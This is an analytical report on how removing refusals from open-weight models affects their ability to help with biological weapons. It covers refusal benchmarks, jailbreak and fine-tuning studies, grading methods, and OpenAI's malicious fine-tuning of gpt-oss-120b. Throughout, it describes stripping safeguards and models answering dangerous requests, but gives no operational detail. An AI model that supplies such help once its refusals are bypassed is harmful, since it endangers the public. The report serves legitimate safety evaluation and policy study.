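The study covers two families of models from 2024, whose safeguards the researchers describe as limited. They didn't test models with safeguards designed to withstand tampering, although they note that later work found such safeguards rather brittle.

RAND has since tested more recent models. In an October 2026 interview with RAND, Steph Guerra said her team had evaluated "a few different open-weight models" and found their capabilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". She described removing the safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. The study of 21 models by FAR.AI and the University of Waterloo, in which every model's safeguards failed, supports her claim about how easy this is.

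Guerra named no models in the interview and gave no scores. She also didn't say whether the team had measured capability before removal, after it, or both. Her account is consistent with a capable model that already had the knowledge before its refusals were removed, but it can't show that accuracy stayed the same. The Llama and Qwen results remain better evidence on that point, even though the models are old.

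The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors could study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

### Models that hardly refuse to begin with

If a released model already answers most harmful requests, removing its refusals can't add much. The best evidence on how often current models refuse comes from SecureBio, the organisation behind part of the 2023 hackathon. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, which fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of these when an ordinary member of the public asks, because they concern either catastrophic risks or research that people could easily misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately borderline.

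Each model received each prompt ten times. Unless the provider's own filter had blocked the request, three smaller models voted on whether the response contained the substance of what the prompt asked for. (Marshall and colleagues use "compliance" for correct behaviour, so on the dangerous prompts a high compliance score in their paper means that a model refused a lot.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest share of any model. Every open-weight model refused less than half. Among these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused the most at 47.1%, followed by the smaller gpt-oss-20b at 37.1% and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 at 33.4%. Models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meta refused less than 30%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%, the lowest of all 52 models.

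Marshall and colleagues didn't test stripped models, but their results show the most that removal could add, which is greatest for models whose developers worked hardest on refusals. DeepSeek-V3.1 already answered 94.4% of the dangerous prompts. If its answers were right 70% of the time, like those of the invented model above, removing all refusals would raise its useful answers from about 66% of prompts to 70%. On the same assumption, the figure for gpt-oss-120b would rise from about 37% to 70%.

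The ceiling depends a good deal on the prompts, though. Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, complied with 18% of the requests that Dombrowski and colleagues sent it, but gave substantive answers to more than 70% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts. Removing its refusals therefore makes a large difference on the first set of prompts and little on the second.

The two teams used different graders, which may explain some of this, but the wording of their questions probably explains more. Dombrowski and colleagues' published examples tend to state a harmful purpose openly, while SecureBio's specialists varied the tone and hid some of the dangerous questions inside research scenarios. Refusal training seems to block openly malicious requests much more effectively than dangerous questions in neutral language. An attacker who words questions carefully would then gain less from a model with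 its safeguards removed than one who asks bluntly, as critics of the hackathon had suspected.

SecureBio's scoring could also understate or overstate what an attacker gains from removing refusals. A partial answer padded with warnings counts as an answer, so a stripped model might give fuller replies to prompts the released model had already "answered", and the refusal rate would not reflect the difference. A reply with only generic information counts as a refusal, even if the model has nothing more specific to give and removing its refusals would not help an attacker.

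Some subjects trigger few refusals in any model. Marshall and colleagues found one theme, which they leave unnamed for safety, on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt. The four strictest models, all Claude models, answered up to 83% of the prompts on it. On that theme, there are almost no refusals to remove, whether the model is open or closed.

A closed model's refusals can also change after its release. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four closed models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in the second run came from the filter around the model, compared with none in the first. Part of the difference between closed and open-weight models in these results is therefore due to filters.

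### When a permissive model is enough

A person who wants an answer of some kind can usually get one without removing a model's safeguards. Marshall and colleagues worked out how many of the 398 dangerous prompts someone could get answered by switching between models. They counted a prompt as refused if a model declined it at least seven times in ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and all 52 models refused the remaining ten.

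SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is right about access to answers but may not hold for their quality, because the test didn't grade accuracy and many of the models that refused least were older or smaller.

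In another invented example, an older model answers 95% of dangerous requests and gets half of those answers right, while a newer one answers 50% and gets 80% right. As released, the older model answers about 48% of all requests correctly and the newer one 40%, so an attacker would do better with the older one. Without refusals, the newer model could reach 80%, so removing them matters most when the model that refuses is also the most knowledgeable.

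## How often are the answers of stripped models correct?

Most tests of stripped models count how often a model answers, and few check whether the answers are right. Dombrowski and colleagues found that stripped Llama and Qwen models did about as well as the originals on harmless multiple-choice biology questions. There is much less evidence on open-ended requests about weapons, where answers have many parts and take some expertise to grade.

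### Tests that only count answers

In April 2026 the AI safety company Alice reported on six open-weight models whose refusals it had removed. It sent 110 harmful requests to both the original and stripped versions. The originals consistently refused, while the stripped models answered 96% to 100% of the requests (Orr, 2026, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*). Biological weapons were one of six categories, along with subjects such as phishing and malware, so each model received only about 18 requests on them if Alice divided the prompts evenly.

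Orr, Alice's co-founder, concludes that any teenager could now get detailed instructions for making drugs or bombs. The instructions may well be detailed, but Orr describes no check of whether the answers were accurate, so the test doesn't show whether the instructions would work.

The Financial Times published tests it had run with Alice in May 2026. According to the Irish Times reprint, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, altered models "responded" to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. One prompt was for a figure that a specialist could have checked quickly, but the article doesn't mention whether the model got it right.

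An August 2026 report by the research group Crimson Flare appears to have assessed the quality of the models' answers. According to Origo's *Baljós figyelmeztetés* (2026), a Hungarian news story based on the Daily Mail's coverage, some models gave only basic or useless advice, while others gave enough detail for the researchers to call their spread a serious national security risk. The press accounts give no scores and don't explain whether the researchers checked the answers against anything or only noticed how specific they were. La Nouvelle Tribune, a French-language news site, cautions that the report doesn't show that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with AI alone.

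Counting answers can mismeasure even compliance. The crudest method searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with five hired raters, who scored 1,361 responses by how much harmful help each one gave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overestimated the raters' scores by 0.48 on average. Many responses contained neither a refusal nor useful information.

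*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, found an even bigger gap. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to three open-weight models, using several kinds of jailbreak (a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals). For one kind, the phrase search counted 144 successes out of 150. A grading model, which scored responses on how specific and convincing they were, counted 4. The researchers also read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request.

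These models could still refuse, and the jailbreak had disrupted their responses. Stripped models are less likely to produce such non-answers, so the gap is probably smaller for them. But a model that complies with every request could have almost any level of accuracy.

### Ways of grading an answer

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade because graders only have to check the answers against a key. But a model may recognise the correct answer among four options when it couldn't have produced that answer itself, so these tests tend to overstate how well it would do without options to choose from. They also can't detect when a model knows every fact in a procedure but puts them together badly.

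For open-ended answers, researchers can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, and have an expert award points for each item. The hackathon's private checklist was a simple rubric. A rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so an answer that includes every listed step can get full marks even if it adds a mistake that ruins the result.

Expert marking is also slow and expensive, so RAND researchers tried to automate it. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on biology questions and on writing instructions for common laboratory techniques. A grading model then marked the instructions against the team's rubrics, and in preliminary checks it did as well as human experts using the same rubrics.

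This is encouraging, and a model could plausibly check an answer against a list more reliably than it could judge the answer from its own knowledge. But when a program and an expert use the same rubric, their agreement doesn't show that the rubric is good. Persaud and colleagues list the sequence of steps and clarity as unsolved problems, and they call for a more rigorous study before anyone draws firm conclusions. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, scored highest in their test.

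A grading model can also work without a rubric specific to the question. StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues built, gives each response a score of

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. The grading model rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a stripped model invents a procedure from start to finish, but writes it up fluently and with precise quantities. If the grading model doesn't notice, the ratings are 5 and 5, and the response gets the maximum score of 1. A correct answer that hedges a good deal might get 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, which comes to 0.5.

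The scores agreed closely with the human raters' scores, so the formula works well for its intended purpose. However, the researchers chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, and none of their six categories was biological weapons. The agreement therefore doesn't show whether a grading model can detect a mistake in virology.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without texts on dangerous biology, changed the formula to deal with part of this problem. Its grading model rated how correct a response was instead of how convincing. The lowest rating meant that someone following the response would almost certainly fail, and the highest that they would almost certainly succeed. This is a better measure, but it requires a grading model that can identify the correct answer. If both models make the same mistake, the grading model will rate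 the wrong response as correct.

Another method compares the model's answer with web search results. It is the only one of these methods that addresses marginal risk, because it discounts whatever a person could have found anyway. The result depends heavily on the quality of the search, since a careless search makes any model look useful. A grader who looks only for information missing from the search results will also credit the model for false details, so the comparison needs a separate check of accuracy.

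### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of zero, the same as a useless answer. This is reasonable for measuring what an attacker could get from a released model, because the attacker gets nothing useful in either case. It causes problems when researchers use the score to compare a released model with its stripped version.

In the invented example below, both versions of a model face the same 100 questions. The released model refuses 60 of them.

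| | Released model | Stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 40 questions the released model answers | 30 | 30 |
| Right, of the 60 it refuses | 0 | 36 |
| Score if refusals count as wrong | 30% | 66% |
| Score on answered questions only | 75% | 66% |

Removing the safeguards neither added to the model's knowledge nor damaged it, but the scoring can suggest otherwise. Counting refusals as wrong makes the model seem to have gained knowledge, as in the earlier example. Leaving refusals out makes it seem damaged, because its accuracy fell from 75% to 66%. The stripped model does exactly as well as before on the 40 questions that both versions answered, and its average is lower because the 60 questions the original model refused were harder.

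Refused questions could well be harder, since requests for little-known details are also more likely to look suspicious. Comparing the two versions only on questions that both answered, and reporting the refusal rate separately, avoids this problem. Dombrowski and colleagues came close to this by recording which answer the released model ranked highest, even where it would have refused. That works for multiple-choice questions but not for essays, because when a model refuses to write an essay, there is nothing to grade.

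### What Tech Against Terrorism checked

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, tried to measure compliance and usefulness together in its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the pilot of which it published in July 2026. It collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, using single questions in English with no follow-up (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). Biology was only a part of the benchmark, which covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, including explosives, edged weapons and obtaining firearms.

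The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which a search for refusal phrases would have missed. The organisation judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond an easy web search. If none of these were full refusals, they made up roughly three-quarters of the 43% that weren't.

That share covers all the models together. For the two stripped models, the organisation gives only the compliance rates mentioned earlier, 89% and 100%. If each of the 27 models received the same number of questions, the two stripped models produced a total of about 185 responses, and only a fraction of those can have concerned biology.

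To compare the models' answers with the web, the testers used automated searches to collect what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time, then graded the difference. For questions involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, they also considered accuracy. On these subjects and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources. Nine gave at least one that the testers judged technically accurate and ready to use. The example they describe of such an answer is about explosives.

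This is better than counting answers, and the web comparison tries to address the objection that everything is already on the internet. But a model needs only one accurate answer out of about 90 to be among the nine, so the figure can't be converted into a rate of accurate answers. The organisation's summaries of the pilot include no separate count for biology. They also omit who judged accuracy and whether the two stripped models were among the nine.

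Tech Against Terrorism warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating" and argues that the severity of the help matters more. The second edition of its test, from October 2026, still mainly measures refusals. It is much larger than the first, with 162 models and 627 questions according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The score out of 100 reflects how consistently a model refuses, with more weight on more severe subjects, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Every stripped model failed. One small Llama model scored 97 as released and about 3 once stripped.

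A drop that large confirms that the refusals had stopped. CBS News also relays the organisation's caveat that the benchmark measures whether a model supplies what the user requested, not whether anyone could use the answer. A stripped model that answered every question fully but falsely would also score close to zero.

### Do the answers get worse when refusals go?

There is some evidence that bypassing a model's refusals makes its answers worse. Most of it comes from studies of jailbreaks, which change the prompt but not the weights.

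Souly and colleagues noticed that several jailbreaks with high published success rates mostly produced vague or incoherent text. To separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability, they applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for a model that other people had already stripped. This model would have answered anyway, so any drop in the quality of its answers had to come from the jailbreak's effect on its ability. The jailbreaks that were best at getting ordinary models to answer tended to lower the stripped model's scores the most. The researchers found a similar result when they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o.

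In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss more exactly. Dangerous answers are hard to grade, so they used questions with known answers and made models refuse to answer them. In most tests, they instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics. They then bypassed the refusals in eight ways and checked whether the answers were still correct.

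They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% after a jailbreak, its "jailbreak tax" is 25%, because it lost a quarter of its original accuracy. The calculation uses only the questions that the model answers after the jailbreak, so remaining refusals don't count as errors.

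Jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, a loss that would take a model from 94% of school maths problems right to between 7% and 8%. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little, and there was no clear connection between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. Larger models didn't generally lose less accuracy. In a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safety training, which used maths problems reworded to sound criminal, accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

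These losses don't apply to stripped models, which users can question directly. A jailbreak often hides the question in a story or rewrites it, and the model has to deal with that while working out the answer. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the stripped model often gave high-quality answers without a jailbreak, and adding jailbreaks made its answers worse.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested this more directly, since one of their eight methods retrained the weights of the two smaller Llama models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, retraining largely preserved accuracy on both maths and biology, including 1,000 questions from the benchmark that Dombrowski and colleagues used. Both studies therefore show that altering a model's weights can leave its accuracy on biology questions largely intact.

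There are two reasons for caution about the retraining result. The refusals were artificial and newly added, so they may have been easier to remove without damaging the model than a developer's own safety training. The retraining also used proper questions and answers from the subject the model had learned to refuse, which may have maintained its accuracy in that subject or repaired damage that a different kind of retraining would have left.

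Altering weights can also worsen a model's answers. One of the two methods that Dombrowski and colleagues used noticeably worsened the models' trivia answers, while the other mostly did very little harm. The best guess seems to be that stripped models in general lose a modest amount of accuracy, which varies with the technique. This is still a guess for long answers about dangerous biology, because both teams measured biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

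### Can a novice spot a wrong answer?

The value of a model that is right 70% of the time depends on whether the user can tell which answers are correct. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether users can. Nikolić and colleagues point out that judging whether a weapon design is good takes significant expertise, which makes grading hard even for human evaluators. They were writing about researchers, but the difficulty must be worse for a beginner. This fits with the hackathon, where participants lost considerable time because of the model's false answers.

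A beginner can catch some errors by looking up isolated facts, or by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If a model had a 70% chance of being right each time, independently, and its wrong answers were all the same, the majority of five answers would be right about 84% of the time. But a model's errors usually aren't independent. A model that learned something false in training will tend to repeat it, and other models trained on much the same text may repeat it too, which makes the user more confident in the mistake.

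Asking repeatedly also means having to choose among the answers. Nguyen and colleagues put each of their 50 requests to an unaltered Llama 2 model 100 times. Every request succeeded at least once when judged by the phrase search, but only half did when judged by the stricter grading model, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic. An automatic scorer had picked the most promising responses for grading. A beginner would have to choose alone, and might well pick the most convincing response, whether or not it was correct.

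Errors also add up over a long procedure. If an answer contains 20 details that must all be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole answer is correct only about 36% of the time. A biologist may spot the wrong detail at once, but a beginner may discover the error only when the work fails, and then won't know which detail was wrong.

The calculation overstates the effect of mistakes, because many mistakes in a real protocol are harmless or easy to fix. It also assumes that the user needs the whole procedure, but a trained biologist may need only one correct detail and can probably recognise it.

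Researchers could test how much of a stripped model's accuracy beginners and biologists can actually use, and the test would not require any dangerous material. They could give both groups the model's answers about ordinary laboratory work, some correct and some not, and ask which ones they would follow. Neither a compliance rate nor a score against an answer key measures this.

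## What happened when OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological misuse?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, along with a study in which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They removed its refusals, which shows what a model already knows, and also trained it to be better at biology, as an attacker with money might. The tuned model answered almost everything and knew a lot of biology, but it was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of OpenAI's own tests it also trailed o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level of biological risk. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

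### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The researchers call their method malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train a released model further to find the most harm someone could do with it. They assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good training infrastructure, can gather specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further.

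OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the level the company calls High. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, with creating known biological threats.

OpenAI's test was much more demanding than the hackathon team's, which spent about $220 altering Llama 2. A more demanding test seems right because nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights.

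The assumption that the attacker couldn't train a model from scratch may not hold. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The blogger thezvi estimates in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that this would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at cloud prices. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might therefore be able to pay for the original training run, and would mainly lack the data and the know-how.

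OpenAI excluded attackers with more resources from the study. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the study's method and gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the researchers trained the model further, rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed about the same. The result was a helpful-only model, a version that answers every request and that developers use for internal testing. Dombrowski and colleagues had found similar results with Llama and Qwen models.

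In the second stage, the researchers tried to make the model better at biology. They trained it to search the web while working on a problem, because browsing had substantially improved the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models. They also trained it on biology questions and tasks from public and internal collections. In early experiments the model had been furthest behind experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so they built extra training tasks for that skill. They note that assembling some of this material probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

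### OpenAI's four tests

OpenAI built the free-response test with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a grading model marks the answers against detailed rubrics. A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, which people in a field have but rarely write down.

The other two tests measure whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about published protocols that contain a serious error, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench does something similar with 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own work. These aren't available online, so they can't have been in a model's training data.

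The table gives the scores in percent. They come from an automated summary on the website Paper Notes, which transcribed them from charts published by Wallace and colleagues, so differences of a point or two shouldn't carry much weight.

| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | Best rival open model | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
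| Free response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The sources disagree slightly about whether the tuned model or o3 did better on the tacit knowledge test. Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on this test and lower on the other three. In the transcribed scores, o3 is one point ahead, and OpenAI also ranks o3 first in the model card. The researchers tested a version from shortly before release, while the model card covers the released one, which may explain the difference. Either way, the two models scored almost the same on that test.

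### Separating willingness from skill

As released, gpt-oss scored 0.0 on the free-response test because it refused the questions. Once the researchers removed its refusals, it scored 62.5%. Browsing and biology training then added another 9 points, so nearly nine-tenths of the total gain on this test came from removing the refusals.

The questions on the other three tests are mostly harmless, and the released model rarely refused them. Removing refusals did not improve these scores overall, with changes of −1, −4 and +0.7 points.

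In the cybersecurity half of the study, the released model never refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and fine-tuning barely raised its scores.

The second stage raised scores less than one might expect from OpenAI's best training methods. In the transcribed scores, browsing added about 4 points on average across the four tests, and the biology training added about 2 more. The released model can already use a browser, so an attacker could probably get part of the browsing gain without any training.

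The researchers also tried having the model answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. This didn't improve its scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting, probably because the model tended to repeat its errors.

The tuned model scored 71.5% on the free-response test, more than three times the experts' 20%, but it's unlikely to be that much better than people with doctorates and laboratory experience. A language model can write a long answer that covers every item on a rubric, while a person may write less and leave out points they know. The test does show that the model could produce a lot of relevant material on a dangerous subject.

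### Why debugging mattered so much

The fine-tuned model scored about 28% on ProtocolQA, even after training aimed specifically at the skill it tests. The 19 scientists who took the test had a median score of 42%, and OpenAI's expert baseline was 54%. On TroubleshootingBench, the model's score was equivalent to getting 13 of 52 questions right, while an expert at the 80th percentile got 19.

OpenAI relied heavily on such results when it judged that models of this generation were below the High threshold. METR points out that o3, which was close to that threshold, had already beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA.

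One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it gave a safety signal no other test provided. METR asked for more checks on it. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed the problem and reran all the models. The new TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols aren't online, then gave a similar result.

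The finding that the tuned model was worse than experts at debugging seems fairly well supported. It is more reassuring about novices than about trained biologists, who can do their own debugging. The model also can't read images, which limits its use in lab work that depends on looking at results.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio ran four more automated tests on the tuned model. The first covers the knowledge needed to work with certain human pathogens, and the second has 200 questions on molecular biology methods. The third has 70 open-ended questions that only a small number of specialists could answer. The last is a virology troubleshooting test, limited to the 101 questions that don't need an image.

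Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The table gives the scores in percent, taken from the same transcription as before.

| Test | Tuned gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 with browsing | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 53.6 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Molecular biology | 48.8 | 44.3 | 47.5 |
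| Specialist biology | 47.9 | 43.1 | 54.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 36.4 | 44.8 | not listed |

The first three rows fit the researchers' description well. The tuned model averages 50.1 on them, o3 50.4 and DeepSeek 46.0. The virology row doesn't fit, because the tuned model scores 8 points below DeepSeek on it, and including it would shrink the tuned model's average lead over DeepSeek to about 1 point. Either the published average leaves that test out or the row was transcribed incorrectly.

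The comparison with DeepSeek has another weakness. The researchers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service, rather than connecting R1 to a browser themselves. They inferred from public statements that the service was running on R1. OpenAI acknowledges that the browsing setup introduced some uncertainty.

Besides these four tests, SecureBio used longer design tasks, tasks in which the model acted as an agent, and manual probing by experts. It concluded overall that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528 without fine-tuning, but remained below o3 in reliability and depth. This assessment is less favourable to gpt-oss than the automated scores alone, and suggests that a model can match o3 on exam questions and still be worse at sustained work.

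### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about hazardous biology by filtering texts on the subject out of the training data and roughly halving the size of several collections of biology-related data.

The researchers tested whether halving the data had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI hadn't made the same cut for o4-mini. If the missing data mattered, o4-mini should have been better at biology once refusals were removed from both models. Their biology scores were similar, so the researchers concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

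This is fairly good evidence that a developer can't make a model much safer just by halving the biology in its training data. Most facts in a large body of text appear many times, so a model can learn them from the half that remains. But the comparison covers only two models and isn't controlled, so other differences between them may affect their performance in biology.

The researchers also tentatively conclude that an attacker may gain little by training the model on extra biology texts. This more comforting conclusion is harder to accept, because the comparison did not cover the hazardous texts that OpenAI filtered out separately. The researchers list adding those texts back as one way an attacker might do better than they did. Halving the biology data is also a different measure from removing a dangerous subject altogether.

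### The rivals had no such training

OpenAI compared its tuned model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which it had fine-tuned or, on the internal tests, given a browser. These models refused some of the free-response questions, so the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers, and jailbreaks can make answers worse. The comparison therefore understates how well the other models could perform for a determined attacker.

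Wallace and colleagues accept the point. They say they couldn't train every model the same way, but that most of the differences in setup favour gpt-oss, so a model that still scores higher really is more capable.

This is a good answer to whether gpt-oss added much in August 2025, since tuning the rivals too could only have made gpt-oss look less exceptional. The transcribed scores also allow a fairer comparison between gpt-oss with its refusals removed and the rivals, all without browsing. In that comparison, the best rival scored higher on three of the four internal tests, and gpt-oss led by about 5 points on TroubleshootingBench. This slightly favors the rivals, because it uses the best of the three for each test.

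These scores don't show how dangerous the best open-weight models already were. If the same training would have lifted Kimi K2 above o3, then open-weight models were closer to the High threshold than the study shows, and gpt-oss would look harmless only compared with models whose worst case nobody had measured. The scores also don't settle whether the existence of other open models can justify releasing a new one.

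Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. thezvi thought OpenAI had made a smaller, cheaper and more effective model, and that at least one of the biology charts showed a potentially substantial jump. The researchers agree that how easily a model can be run and fine-tuned could matter, as could how often it makes things up.

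gpt-oss seems weak at recalling obscure facts. In OpenAI's test of short factual questions, the released model without a browser got 17% right and 78% wrong. A user who relied on it for obscure details would have to check nearly all of them.

### Judging uplift without people

The High threshold is a level of uplift, but the study didn't have participants attempt tasks with gpt-oss. The researchers compared its answers with those of experts, which is a reasonable way to look for warning signs but doesn't measure how much further a novice would get with the model's help.

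OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that would hold an attacker back. They also say their paper wasn't meant to settle how risky the release was, because OpenAI decides that from a wider range of evidence. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High level.

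Comparing the tuned model with o3 doesn't remove the problem, because OpenAI had rated o3 partly with the same kinds of test. The tuned model may also have been only just under the High threshold, since it was a little below o3, which was itself close to the threshold. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun treating another of its systems, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how thin the margin was, because the company hasn't published the threshold. METR asked for clear criteria and a justification of them. OpenAI first replied that it makes these decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it didn't share them, explain the reasoning behind them, or say how it had registered them. Outsiders can compare the scores with the expert baselines but can't tell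 what score would have led OpenAI to a different conclusion. This is probably the study's most serious weakness as a basis for a release.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. Partly because of this review, OpenAI added a new debugging test and more training data on debugging, and reported refusals more clearly. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned thresholds.

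The review improved the study, but it was limited. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked from an early draft, descriptions of the training data, and transcripts of tests on a tuned version of o4-mini. It didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to the unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

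None of the reviewers repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI says the work takes a lot of resources, so it asked outsiders to examine its methods and results instead. Reviewers might not notice if OpenAI had trained the model less effectively than it could have, and the resulting low scores would look the same as those of a safe model. SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model itself, which makes its results better evidence in one respect, but it could only test the version OpenAI had made.

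Early reactions collected by thezvi were mostly favourable to the testing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company with actually fine-tuning the model, getting useful feedback and disclosing which advice it had taken. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. He expected the release to make the world safer on balance, but he saw about a 25% chance that people would later think the model had been High risk by OpenAI's own standard. This is only one person's estimate, but 25% is a high chance of a wrong rating when OpenAI can't undo the release.

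### A comparison that has dated

SecureBio treated DeepSeek R1-0528 as the most capable open-weight model available when it began its work. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's tests, but in its own follow-up, OpenAI found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the best models of that summer, including o3. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. OpenAI has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and there are newer open-weight models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The finding that a fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High may still be right, but an attacker today would start from a stronger model, and the 2025 scores don't show what the same training would do to it.

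The models in the study have since been superseded, but OpenAI still used ProtocolQA, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench for GPT-5.5 Instant, so it could put a newer open-weight model through the same training and compare the results directly. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They nevertheless keep the original comparison in the 2026 conference version of their paper, and conclude from it that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

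## Can fine-tuning restore biological knowledge left out of training?

When OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss, it gave access to knowledge the model already had. An attacker would have to teach a model any subject it never learned. Whether a developer can safely publish a model trained without virology, as 1a3orn suggested after the hackathon, depends on how hard that teaching is.

In August 2025 *Deep Ignorance* tested models whose training data had been filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. These models withstood far more fine-tuning than models with other safeguards. But an attacker who already had suitable texts could do that much fine-tuning for less than $100 in computing, and the filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included the relevant text.

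### Models that never read the material

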